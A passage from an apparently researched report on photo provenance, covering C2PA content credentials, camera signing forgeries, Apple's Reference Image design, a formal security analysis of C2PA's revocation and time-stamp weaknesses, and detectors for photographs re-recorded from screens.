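A single success shows that forgery is possible and sets an upper limit on its cost. The Z6III sold for $2,697 in the United States in September 2025, according to Nikon Rumors, so Horshack's forgery would have required about $5,400 for two cameras and a few weeks of spare time. Each additional fake would have cost almost nothing. This might be too much trouble for a scammer, but it is very little for a campaign trying to swing an election.

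None of this evidence shows how many people have used genuine cameras to sign false images. The food pilots couldn't measure cheating because their volunteers were honest. Security demonstrations have the opposite bias, because they come from unusually skilled people who look for flaws and publicize them. Successful forgers have good reason to keep quiet, and their pictures pass inspection.

Katalov asked in ElcomSoft's 2010 announcement how anyone could know that others hadn't been faking Canon's signatures for years. Nobody could, but such forgery may have been rare because forgers had little reason to fake a credential that nobody asked to see. Two of Katalov's own examples of famous hoaxes, a news photograph of Beirut with added smoke that Reuters published in 2006 and the "tourist guy" on top of the World Trade Center, fooled people or spread widely without a forged signature.

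heise online judged for a similar reason that few actual fakes had come from the Nikon fault, since hardly anyone was using Content Credentials yet. This is a sensible guess, though not a count, and it says little about a future in which viewers expect a credential.

Attacks on identity checks suggest what might happen then. Banks and other firms often ask new customers for a live selfie, so a fake one can be worth money. Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reports that researchers at Cybernews found a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear as a live camera feed during these checks. The toolkit is unrelated to C2PA, and its existence doesn't show how many people use it. But somebody thought it worth building once firms relied on camera feeds to protect something valuable.

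The likelihood ratio still can't be calculated because the share of fakes that carry a valid credential is unknown. The Nikon and Pixel demonstrations are consistent with the hypothetical 0.01% in the earlier example, and equally consistent with a share high enough to make a credential useless.

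## Hardware designs: signing at the image sensor

In most phones and cameras, the image sensor sends unsigned raw data over a short internal connection to the main processor, which turns the data into a picture and then signs it. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that this connection normally has no encryption and no check on where the data comes from. Someone who opens the device can therefore feed in fake footage, and the processor will treat it as the camera's own.

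The device then signs an image it did not capture, which Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out". Several engineers have therefore tried to protect the image earlier, either at the sensor or on its way to the processor.

### Protecting the path to the processor

Jang's design puts four protections on the connection.

| Protection | How it works | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | The sensor and processor prove to each other that they are genuine parts | Connecting another source in place of the camera |
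| Confidentiality | The sensor encrypts the image data | Watching the camera's feed from inside the device |
| Integrity | The sensor computes a short code from the data and a secret key, and the processor checks it | Changing the data on the way |
| Replay protection | Each frame's code covers a running number, and the processor rejects repeats | Recording genuine data and sending it again later |

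Confidentiality protects the photographer's privacy more than the truth of the picture. Replay protection is important for preventing forgery. Without it, someone could record the data for a picture of an empty street and resend it on the day of a protest. The old data would still have a correct code because the sensor produced it.

These codes are weaker than signatures in one respect. Checking a code requires the secret key, and anyone with the key can also produce codes. The processor can therefore use the codes to verify that the data came from the sensor, but a newspaper reader can't.

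To convince outsiders, Jang adds a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware separates from the operating system and apps. This environment checks the sensor's data, converts it to a JPEG, writes a C2PA manifest and signs it. Ordinary software receives only the signed file. In principle this would have stopped the attack on the Pixel, whose security chip signed whatever a compromised phone sent it. An attacker would have to break into the trusted environment.

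The manifest could also state that the picture came through a protected path, so that a viewer could distinguish it from a picture signed by an ordinary app. Jang also wants the time and location to come from trusted hardware rather than the operating system.

The design has two drawbacks. Modern phones process pictures heavily, and all the software that does this would have to run inside the protected area, which would create more places for a flaw. Each device also signs with its own key, which Jang presents as a way for photographers to prove authorship. But the key would also let anyone see that two pictures came from the same device, which could be dangerous for someone who photographs police violence.

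Jang rates the design's tamper resistance "Very High" and rates ordinary software signing "Zero" for establishing a picture's origin. These are the designer's own ratings of an architecture and a plan to build it. They follow sensibly from the reasoning, but they don't show how well a finished camera would resist attack.

The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for connections inside electronic devices, has published similar protections as its Camera Security Framework. Jang arrived at the four protections independently and found the framework during development. One of the framework's specifications covers how parts identify each other, another adds authentication codes to the image data, and a third lists approved sets of ciphers. Manufacturers can choose a set that protects only integrity, or one that can also encrypt the data if the device has the necessary hardware.

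The alliance wrote the framework mainly for cars, whose driver-assistance computers must verify that video comes from the car's own cameras. Its protection ends at the processor, so outsiders have nothing to check. Cars are also an easier case because drivers rarely want to feed false video to their own driver-assistance systems, while the owner of a signing camera may be the forger.

### Apple's digital negative

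On 9 September 2026 Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and six days later it published a technical paper. Apple (2026) starts with a problem that any sensor-signing scheme has to solve, which is that raw sensor data doesn't look like a photograph. Each point on a typical colour sensor records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two in a step called demosaicing. A signature on the raw data therefore doesn't match the finished picture, but if the phone signs the finished picture instead, nothing protects the steps in between.

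Apple split the process in two. The phone makes a signed "digital negative" from the raw data, and Apple's servers can later "develop" it into a viewable picture, the reference image. The steps below draw on Apple's paper and two other accounts, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) and *Apple Reference Image* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Apple briefed Sam Gregory, of the human rights group WITNESS, before the launch.

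1. On the production line, each sensor generates its own pair of keys and never releases the private one. Apple certifies the public key and records which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, the phone's security chip.
2. The photographer turns the feature on in the phone's settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts in a state where its own built-in software can't change the pixels.
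3. When the photographer takes a picture, the sensor signs the raw pixels together with a time token that the phone already holds.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as focal length and digital zoom. The phone then requests a second time stamp.
5. The phone stores all this as a digital negative, alongside an ordinary photograph that the owner can edit as usual.
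6. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, and score the raw data for signs of fraud.
7. The servers convert the negative to a JPEG with as little processing as possible, and Apple's signing service signs the result. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature.

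The sensor signs the pixels before the operating system receives them. If the design works, someone who takes over the phone's software can't swap in another picture without breaking the signature. Reference mode also leaves out the kind of blending feature that compromised image signing on Nikon's Z6III.

Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, did not understand why any of this needed Apple's cloud. According to Apple's paper, an intruder who controlled the phone could alter the picture during processing there, but would have no such control over a server. This shifts trust from the phone to Apple, which tries to limit the trust required by letting outside experts examine the software. According to Rechsteiner, a tamper-evident public log lists every version that Apple runs. A secret change would therefore be risky for Apple, but only if outsiders read the code and watch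 the log.

Apple calls its first requirement "semantic authenticity", meaning that the reference image faithfully shows what the sensor captured. Rechsteiner notes that this establishes where a picture came from, not whether the scene was genuine. Gregory adds that Apple's paper does not specify whether the fraud check looks for photographs of screens.

### A window instead of a clock

Most cameras take the time from a clock that the owner can set. Apple brackets the moment of capture with two time stamps from its own service. The phone requests a new time token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one.

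Suppose the latest token dates from 14:02, the photographer takes the picture at 14:09, and the phone gets its second stamp at 14:10. The sensor signed the 14:02 token together with the pixels, so it can't have signed them before 14:02. The second stamp shows that the picture existed by 14:10. A C2PA time stamp supplies only this later limit, so it can show that a file is at least a certain age but not that it is recent.

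The window widens when the phone has no connection. Someone who photographs a protest on the second day of a five-day internet shutdown may be able to prove only that the picture dates from roughly those five days. That would refute a claim that the picture shows last year's protest, but it wouldn't settle whether the police fired on Tuesday or Wednesday. If Apple can't verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earlier limit because the feature did not exist before then.

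### Anonymity, fraud scores and revocation

Because everyone's reference images carry the same signature, an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. This is Apple's main improvement on Jang's design. Gregory also credits Apple with not collecting location data, which is easy to get wrong and can expose the photographer.

Apple's paper states that an outside observer can't link two pictures and that nobody, including Apple, can see what they show. That doesn't rule out Apple linking them. Apple can revoke every picture from a particular sensor, so its systems must keep some connection between pictures and sensors. Before the launch, 9to5Mac reported from code in a test version of iOS 27 that only certain sensor information and photo metadata would leave the private servers. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected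 to making a photographer's anonymity depend on Apple's cloud. A photographer who hands someone an undeveloped negative probably gives up more privacy, since the negative still carries signatures specific to the device.

Revoking by sensor is still valuable because Apple could discredit one phone's pictures without affecting anyone else's. Nikon had to cancel every certificate it had issued, and Google had no reliable way to single out a compromised Pixel. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's concession that "no security system is perfect", which Apple gives as its reason for building the revocation system.

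Apple first has to notice the fraud, though. Its servers use a neural network to score how well the raw data matches the physical characteristics expected from a real sensor of that type. According to Gregory, they also keep a running score for each sensor, and if its pictures drift too far from what is expected, Apple can revoke all of them.

Apple keeps the workings of this model private. Gregory finds this defensible because publishing them would help forgers, much as makers of honey syrup learned to avoid the traces that laboratories looked for. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often the model rejects a genuine picture or accepts a fake. A running score, like the volume checks, could miss a forger who signs only one fake.

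The negative would be the best evidence in a later dispute because it contains the raw data. But once a photographer develops it, the phone moves it to the deleted photos folder and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. Photographers who expect someone to challenge a picture should probably save the negative.

The signature on the developed picture should last much longer. It combines RSA-3072, a widely used method, with ML-DSA-87, a newer one designed to resist quantum computers, so a forger should have to break both. This matters for photographs of war crimes, which a court may need to assess decades later.

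### What Apple's paper can establish

Apple's paper explains what the company intended and why, in enough detail for others to criticise the reasoning. The goal is for a picture to remain trustworthy even if someone tampers with the sensor, uses common cryptographic attacks or takes over the phone's software. Apple believes that no other commercially available system meets these requirements, which it wrote itself.

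As of early December 2026, no researcher seems to have published a successful attack on the system. This is weak evidence that the system is secure, because the feature is less than three months old. Buchanan's forged Pixel photograph appeared almost a year after Google announced the Pixel's top assurance level in September 2025.

Someone who extracted the sensor's private key could sign invented raw data on an ordinary computer. They would still need matching signatures from the Secure Enclave and data good enough to pass the fraud score, and Apple could revoke that one sensor if it noticed. The damage should therefore be smaller than at Canon, where a stolen key cast doubt on other people's photographs. But this conclusion is based on the design, and the Pixel's design also looked strong on paper.

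### Why offline devices are harder to trust

Apple's phone can take a reference picture without a connection but needs a server to complete the checks. Microsoft concluded in January 2026 that ordinary offline devices can't provide high-confidence provenance. It defines high confidence as the ability, under defined conditions, to validate claims about a file's origin and changes with certainty. It considers secure hardware inside the device essential.

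Microsoft's reasoning depends on who controls the machine. When a cloud service signs a picture, its user can't reach the signing software, and the people who run the service usually want it to work properly. On a PC, the owner is normally the administrator, and most operating systems let an administrator inspect, change or replace any program, including the one that writes manifests. The hardware may stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key.

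Phones are easier to secure because their makers restrict what the owner can do. Android and iOS can detect when someone has removed those restrictions, and they shield a program from other apps and from the phone's owner. They can also attest that the expected signing program is running unmodified.

To match this, PC makers and software companies would have to redesign most applications. Parts of each program would need to run in protected hardware, and microphones and cameras might need secure connections to that hardware. The system might also have to deny signatures to programs not on an approved list and reject statements supplied by the user. People buy PCs partly because they can install and change whatever they like, so many owners would probably resist.

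Microsoft called the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, citing Google's description of the Pixel. Seven months later, Buchanan's forgeries showed that a phone can pass its checks while someone else controls it. Phones still look easier to secure than PCs, but by a smaller margin than Microsoft's account suggests. Apple's approach relies less on a phone's report about its own condition, because the servers check the sensor's signature directly.

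Microsoft also worries that if weakly protected devices add valid manifests with wrong information, people may stop trusting manifests from well-protected services too. Yet it doesn't want provenance confined to online services, because the most secure services are neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. It wants secure capture to be widely available, including where internet access is unreliable. Apple's negative partly meets this need, since a photographer can store it until the connection returns, but only if they have a compatible phone.

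### Who can take a reference image

The cheapest phone with the feature cost $1,199 at launch. The feature works only with the main camera, not the phone's other lenses.

The photographer also has to choose Reference mode before taking the picture. A photojournalist on assignment can do that, but someone who sees an explosion from a bus will probably use whatever mode the phone is in. Rechsteiner expects reference images to look less brilliant than ordinary iPhone photographs because they get only basic processing, so casual users have another reason to leave the mode off.

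Apple did not offer the feature in China or the European Union at launch, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) and the German report *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos*. Together, those places have more than a fifth of the world's population. Apple gave no reason, according to the German report. The feature was still unavailable in the EU on 13 October, when Fabry (2026) explained it to Dutch readers in *Apple Reference Image*.

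Readers also need an Apple device, because a reference image opens only on iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27. Gregory says Apple has promised support for other companies' viewers. Until that happens, a newspaper reader with an Android phone has to rely on someone else to confirm that the check succeeded. The signed version also cannot be edited, so a newspaper that crops or captions the picture has to publish the reference image next to its own version for readers to compare.

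The system is unusually dependent on Apple, which certifies the sensors, runs the time service, develops the negatives, signs the results and decides what to revoke. If Apple closed the service, undeveloped negatives might become much less useful. But central control also lets Apple fix a fault without getting competitors to agree, and a rejected device can't be certified by a more lenient authority. C2PA spreads control among several authorities and many manufacturers, which makes it slower to repair but less vulnerable to one company abandoning it.

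The larger risk is to people who can't take part. About fifteen years ago, people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS responded by building their own tools for trustworthy capture and argued that every camera should have a mode for showing what was real. Apple has now built something close to that mode for two expensive phones, but few witnesses in a war zone are likely to own one.

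People with older phones would be at a disadvantage if viewers started to expect signatures. A missing signature is strong evidence against a picture only when nearly all real pictures of that kind are signed. That could become true of news agencies' photographs long before it is true of bystanders'. Viewers who expected bystanders' pictures to be signed too would wrongly dismiss much genuine evidence. Microsoft recognises this danger and asks the industry to work on display choices and media literacy so that people don't discredit authentic media that lacks provenance.

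Legislation will widen access slowly. Microsoft describes a California law under which devices produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must give users the option to include provenance data in what they capture. The law won't add the option to phones people already own. Microsoft fears that the law's loose wording will lead platforms to display unsigned metadata that anyone can edit.

People with older phones can use capture apps such as ProofMode, which grew out of work by Gregory's group and the Guardian Project. Jang's criticism of software signing applies to these apps, because an app can sign only the pixels it receives from the phone. The records can still be useful, especially when several people at the same event make them independently.

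## Formal analysis: revoking trust and certifying products under C2PA

Revocation is C2PA's main way of dealing with a device known to be untrustworthy. Nikon revoked the certificates behind Horshack's forged pictures in 2025, but months later a validator that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard still reported one of the forgeries as valid.

The Nikon result comes from a security analysis that Golaszewski and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in June. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The other two are Neal Krawetz, who runs the computer forensics firm Hacker Factor, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. The analysis covers version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, a selection of validators, version 0.1 of the programme that certifies products, and Google's Pixel 10 phone.

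They found that C2PA makes only two security claims, and they added three goals that they think any provenance system needs.

| Goal | Set by | What it requires | Main weakness found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect changes to the signed statements | Validators accept revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | Validators accept revoked certificates |
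| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | The signing device and the validator agree on the time stamp | Someone can swap the time stamp |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Validators using the same version and trust lists give the same answer | Validators contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file | Some parts lie outside the hash |

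### What a formal analysis can prove

Formal protocol analysis models a security system as messages passing between parties and uses software to search for ways an attacker could interfere. The attacker in such a model can usually read, block, replace or invent messages but can't break a signature or a hash. The researchers used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which starts from what one party has seen and works out every essentially different way the rest of the exchange could have gone.

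If a validator receives a manifest with a good signature and the private key is safe, the key's holder must have signed exactly the assertions in that manifest. The two sides therefore agree on the assertions, which is the property C2PA most needs. The same reasoning does not establish agreement on the time stamp, because the signer may have obtained one stamp while the validator sees another.

A result like this applies to every product that follows the specification, including future ones, whereas a test covers only the products tested. But it depends on the model, which wouldn't normally include a screen in front of the lens or a bug in the camera's software. Formal analysis can also prove that someone could swap a time stamp, but not whether anyone has done it.

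Only the time stamp finding comes from the formal models. The researchers found the other weaknesses by reading the specification and testing files in public validators. The examples show that failures happen, but not how often.

The researchers conclude in their summary that C2PA meets none of the five goals. This is harsher than what Golaszewski and colleagues wrote in the announcement of a February 2026 talk, which was that C2PA does make its assertions tamper-evident. The two statements are consistent if the second assumes that the signing key is secure. Nobody can forge a manifest without a key, but somebody with a compromised key can sign anything, and validators that ignore revocation will accept it. The harsher conclusion is about how badly the system recovers after a key is compromised.

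### Revocation checks that validators may skip

The authority that issued a certificate can run an online service that reports whether the certificate has been revoked. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, a validator can either read a signed status report that the signing device fetched at signing and attached to the manifest, or query the service when someone opens the file.

An attached report offers little protection against a dishonest device. It usually dates from the time of signing, before anyone has found the fault, and the specification only recommends attaching one. Software that handles the file later can add a newer report, but a forger has no reason to do so. The remaining check is the online query, which the specification makes optional. A validator that skips the query records that it did so, and can still report the manifest as trusted.

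C2PA made the query optional to protect privacy, because asking about a certificate can reveal which file a person is viewing. Someone checking a leaked photograph under a repressive government could have good reason to avoid that. The usual alternative is a revocation list, which the authority publishes for everyone to download. C2PA forbids signing software from using these lists on the grounds that they are large and slow to download.

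Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a mistake because lists protect privacy better than queries do. They seem to be right about privacy, since everyone downloads the same list and the authority can't tell which certificate a reader is checking. The list's size could become a real problem if an authority had to withdraw certificates from millions of phones at once, but a large download is arguably better than no check.

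Google (2026) has published validator code that follows version 2.4 of the standard. The code rejects a file if an attached report shows that the certificate was revoked, but it skips the optional check with the online service.

In the Nikon case, the researchers opened Horshack's AI-generated picture in two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so Verifieddit's correct result lacked the most useful explanation.

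The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and their test to more than six months later. Horshack's forced check in September 2025, which PetaPixel reported, points to an earlier revocation. An earlier date also fits the researchers' timeline better, since their summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after November.

In September 2025, Horshack asked the maintainers of a widely used C2PA checking tool to make revocation checks the default. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6III. But Nikon couldn't control what other companies' validators did. Even a revocation as precise as Apple's, which can single out one sensor, has no effect if the viewer's software doesn't check for it.

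### Swapped time stamps

A C2PA time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. Someone without the signing key can therefore remove or replace the stamp without breaking the signature. The researchers altered the stamp on a sample image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

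An honest time service stamps only the present moment, so swapping the time stamp should be able to make a picture look newer but not older. Someone could therefore present a picture of last summer's riot as this week's, with the original camera's signature intact. The specification limits this by requiring validators to reject a manifest if its trusted time stamp falls outside the signing certificate's validity period. A picture signed under a one-year certificate could be made to look at most a year newer. A viewer might also detect the swap by comparing the time stamp with other dates in the manifest.

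In Buchanan's lottery ticket demonstration, the time stamp was genuine but covered none of the picture. Here somebody has changed the time stamp on a genuine picture, so fixing one weakness would not fix the other.

The researchers suggest putting evidence of the time inside the signed data, as an assertion. Apple does something similar when its sensor signs a time token together with the pixels.

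### A location anyone can edit

Version 2.2 of the standard allowed signing devices to leave a file's ordinary metadata out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS position. The researchers changed the position in one of the phone's photographs, and a conforming validator from ProofMode displayed the false location without detecting the change.

The phone complied with the standard throughout. C2PA guarantees detection of changes only in the parts of a file that the hash covers, so this example violates the researchers' goal of strong file integrity but not C2PA's own goal. A reader who sees a location on a validator's screen can still be misled, because they may reasonably assume that the signature protects it.

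The gap again exists for privacy. A photographer may need to delete a location after taking the picture, and a hash covering the location would then fail. But C2PA's specification already has a way to remove a signed assertion later and record that something is missing. The researchers propose a different method that uses additional signatures. Either method could let a photographer delete a location without letting a stranger replace it.

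Validators could also warn people when a file's hash leaves out more than the manifest. The specification has a status code for this, but the code is informational, not a failure, so a validator can record it and still call the file valid.

### Why validators disagree

Besides the Nikon picture, the researchers found files on which validators disagreed about whether AI had generated the content. The standard makes some disagreement likely, because each validator is required to support only one version of it. A validator may also ignore any part of a manifest it doesn't recognise and process the rest, and may let users add their own trust lists.

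Manifests made under version 2.2 didn't state which version they followed, so a validator couldn't be sure which rules to apply. The consistency goal in the formal analysis covers only validators with the same version and the same lists, so other validators can disagree without violating it. But a reader who gets "valid" from one site and "invalid" from another has no practical way to tell which is right, and a forger can choose which site to link to.

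### Honest files that stop validating

An image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025. A year later it failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker and Adobe's, although nobody had changed the file.

The researchers attribute failures like this partly to expired certificates, since a file without a trusted time stamp passes validation only until its certificate expires. C2PA promises on its conformance page that content signed under the older trust list while its certificate was valid will "always be considered valid" under the older rules, but a validator can apply this rule only if it can tell when the content was signed.

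US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and another federal rule sets two years for political advertisements. A file with a one-year certificate and no time stamp would fail validation well before either period ended. This is a bad failure for an election office, because a voter who sees an error when checking an old notice may conclude that someone forged it.

This weakness is the easiest to avoid, since the signer only has to add a time stamp before the certificate runs out.

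### Who certifies the products

C2PA's conformance programme covers products that create manifests, validators, and certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement, supplies diagrams and documents, and answers questions from the programme's staff. Makers of signing products also explain in a template how the product generates and stores its keys and prevents misuse. Approved products go on a public list, and certificate authorities on the official trust list can issue signing certificates only to those products.

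The C2PA conformance programme launched with two assurance levels, although notes from a May 2025 talk in Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) mention four. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by SSL.com, a certificate authority on the trust list, Level 1 is more flexible, while Level 2 requires hardware protection for keys and fresh evidence of the device's security. C2PA sets each product's maximum level according to its design. The certificate on an individual phone states that phone's own level, which may be lower.

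The levels grade only signing products, so a validator that never checks revocation isn't penalized. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. They also found that certification relies largely on applicants' self-reports, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code.

By contrast, C2PA says that its list "guarantees interoperability across products in the Content Credentials ecosystem", and SSL.com describes a technical evaluation that confirms a product implements the standard correctly. These accounts are compatible with the criticism if the evaluation consists of reading the applicant's documents. However, two conforming validators that disagree about one picture are fairly strong evidence against C2PA's guarantee. Certification could still be useful as a filter, because a company that has signed a legal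 agreement and described its key storage is easier to hold responsible than one that has done neither.

The programme also has a conflict of interest, because C2PA's steering committee governs it and the coalition's members include companies that submit products for certification. SSL.com sells certificates to successful applicants, and gives premium-plan customers templates and specialist help with their applications. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when factories no longer chose or paid them and engineers re-checked their readings. C2PA's applicants, by contrast, pay for certificates and help, and independent re-checks are still only a recommendation from outside critics.

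### What has changed since

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of their suggestions before the study came out. Version 2.3 lets a manifest specify which version of the standard it follows, and lets an editing program record which trust list it used to check earlier material. The first Pixel 10 software had left important camera metadata out of the signed record. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

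C2PA does not seem to have published a reply to the study. C2PA (2025) answered earlier critics before the study appeared, and the specification gives the coalition's reasons for making revocation checks optional.

The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This seems right for anyone who depends on whatever public validator is available. A newspaper that runs its own validator can avoid two of the problems by turning on revocation checks and ignoring any location the hash doesn't cover. It would still have to confirm a picture's date some other way.

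Krawetz is not a neutral observer. The software engineer Goedecke writes that Krawetz "seems to have led the anti-C2PA charge", and Krawetz has evaluated the standard in detail since its introduction in 2021. Krawetz also runs FotoForensics, a photo analysis service that offers another way to examine suspicious pictures. These are reasons to be careful with the study's broader judgements, such as its claim that premature adoption could make misinformation worse. They matter much less for the individual findings, which anyone can check by opening the same file in two validators and comparing the results.

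## Re-recording: photographs of screens and tests for them

A camera with a secure signing key, a valid certificate and flawless software can still sign a false picture. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who edits a wallet out of a photograph, displays the result on a television and photographs the screen with a signing camera. The new file looks like an ordinary picture of a scene with no wallet, and its signature is genuine.

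Better cryptography would not prevent deception by re-recording, because every signed statement can be true, as in C2PA's own example of a photographed television. C2PA acknowledges the problem, but Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and some supporters have overstated what the standard delivers.

Re-recording also defeats time stamps. If someone photographs last year's riot from a screen today, the time stamp will correctly show today's date, even with Apple's pair of stamps. A signed location is more of an obstacle, since the screen may be far from the scene it shows. But Liu and colleagues point out that many pictures don't suggest a particular time or place, and that satellite positioning is unavailable indoors and cheap to fake.

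### An old weakness in copy protection

Designers of copy protection met this problem before photographers did, and it became known as the analog hole or analog gap. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) explain in *AMMEBA* that any protection on a film or song has to come off before an audience can see or hear it, and someone can then record it again.

Re-recording is also a problem in image forensics, where examiners look for the small statistical irregularities that editing software leaves in a picture. In *Rebroadcast Attacks*, Fan, Agarwal and Farid (2018) define a rebroadcast attack as altering an image and then photographing it again. The second camera adds consistent noise to the whole frame, which can wipe out the irregularities. Researchers had already built detectors for such pictures, but machine learning was making them easier to evade, so Fan and colleagues analysed how detection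 holds up through repeated rounds of attack and defence.

People have also held up printed photographs, and later screens, to fool face-recognition systems. Liu and colleagues note that forgers used to have no need to re-record a picture to deceive the public, because they could just post the fake. Signing cameras change this, since a fake re-recorded with one gains a credential that the original lacked.

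### How often it happens, and whether people notice

The best available count of photographs of screens comes from Dufour and colleagues, who studied the media behind false claims online. Their 83 trained raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, then described about 46,600 pairings of a claim and an image in more detail. They classed a picture as an "analog gap" image if it showed a screen whose content mattered to the claim. Such pictures stayed below 5% of the total, and their share had been falling for several years when the data ended in November 2023. Dufour and colleagues suspect that most had innocent causes, such as people not knowing how to take a screenshot.

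This count is a poor guide to forgery. Raters could apply the label only if they could tell that the picture showed a screen, so they would probably have mistaken a skilful re-recording for an ordinary photograph. The data also come from a time when a fake gained little from having a credential. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since.

Viewers are unlikely to spot re-recordings themselves. Liu and colleagues showed 43 students 16 photographs each, half of them re-recorded from large, high-quality televisions. The students knew this and had read definitions of both kinds, yet they classified only 50.15% correctly, no better than guessing.

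The students recognised 44% of the re-recordings. Liu and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 56.1%, but the overall score matches only if 56.1% is the share of originals that the students recognised, which would put false alarms at about 44%. The students came from one university and saw the pictures on a 14-inch laptop. A picture editor with a larger screen might do better, but someone scrolling on a phone would probably do worse.

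### Looking for traces of the screen

A screen is a grid of tiny lights, and a camera sensor is a grid of light detectors. When the two grids don't line up, wavy bands called moiré patterns can appear in the picture. Re-recorded pictures also tend to have softer edges, uneven brightness and shifted colours. Software can learn to recognise these traces from examples.

Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating S-RAHA*, built a detector for re-recorded photographs to stop people on dating apps from using a second phone to photograph a private picture on the first phone's screen and forward it. They collected 1,500 original photographs and 1,500 re-recordings, trained the detector on 70% of them and tested it on 450 others. It missed 0.89% of the re-recordings and wrongly flagged 1.78% of the originals.

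If one signed photograph in a thousand were a re-recording, a detector with those rates would catch 99 of the 100 re-recordings among 100,000 signed photographs. It would also flag about 1,780 genuine pictures, so about 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. Sood and colleagues' false alarms came mostly from pictures that were blurred, heavily compressed or taken through glass. A photographer running from tear gas or shooting through a car window might well take such pictures.

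The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures. A detector can do well on such a test by learning quirks of particular phones, screens or subjects, and then fail elsewhere. *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) measured this effect by training three detectors on pictures of identity documents and testing them on shop receipts. Receipts are real, flat objects with folds, creases and printed text. The test set had 497 direct photographs of receipts and 804 re-recordings, which Vinogradov made with three phones and two laptops.

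The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random re-recording as more suspicious than a random direct photograph. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50.

| Detector | Familiar kind of document | Receipts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained from scratch | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| Network first trained on general photographs | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| Network built on a large general-purpose vision model | 87.1 | 82.2 |

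All three detectors did about equally well on the familiar documents, so a buyer who saw only those results could have chosen one that was useless on receipts. The last detector did much better on receipts, probably because its underlying model had already been trained on a far wider range of images. But with a score of 82, it still ranks the pair wrongly nearly one time in five. Black-and-white receipts are a narrow sample, so results on other subjects could be better or worse.

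Earlier results were more encouraging. Gholam-Zadeh, Upenik and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% in most cases for photographs of passports on LCD monitors, in experiments that included unfamiliar cameras (*Machine learning based detection of digital documents maliciously recaptured from displays*, 2020). Their detector dealt only with passports, whereas Vinogradov changed the subject matter as well as the devices.

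Liu and colleagues argue that no detector can learn the traces of every display on the market, and newer high-resolution screens leave fainter traces. Photographs of printed pictures and projections may show no screen pattern at all.

### Measuring depth

Another approach is to measure the shape of whatever is in front of the lens. Liu and colleagues' system compares two estimates of depth, because rejecting everything flat would also reject photographs of real walls, floors and documents.

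1. A time-of-flight sensor in the phone sends out light and uses the reflection to measure the distance to each part of the scene.
2. Software trained on many photographs estimates how far away each part appears to be, judging from the picture alone.
3. The system divides the scene into surfaces and compares the two estimates. If the picture appears to have depth where the sensor found a flat surface, the system highlights that area for the viewer.

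A photograph of a plain wall passes because the sensor and the software both estimate a flat surface. A photograph of a television showing a street fails because the sensor detects a flat panel while the software estimates the depth of a street scene. The test depends on this error in the software's estimate, which is much like the error a person makes when looking at the screen.

Liu and colleagues tested their system on 78 re-recordings from televisions, a projector and cardboard cut-outs, and on 44 ordinary scenes, all separate from the pictures used to develop it. The system caught 94.81% of the re-recordings on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03% on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. On the Samsung, it wrongly flagged 17.78% of the ordinary scenes. They report a false alarm rate of 0.02% on the iPhone, but a single false alarm among about 45 scenes would be 2%, so they probably printed a fraction as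 a percentage. With so few scenes, the iPhone's true rate could be as high as about 12%.

On the iPhone, about 98% of genuine scenes pass and about 5% of re-recordings do, so a pass makes the odds that the camera photographed the scene directly about 19 times as high. On the Samsung, a pass makes them only about 3 times as high. Both estimates are for a forger who hasn't tried to beat the test.

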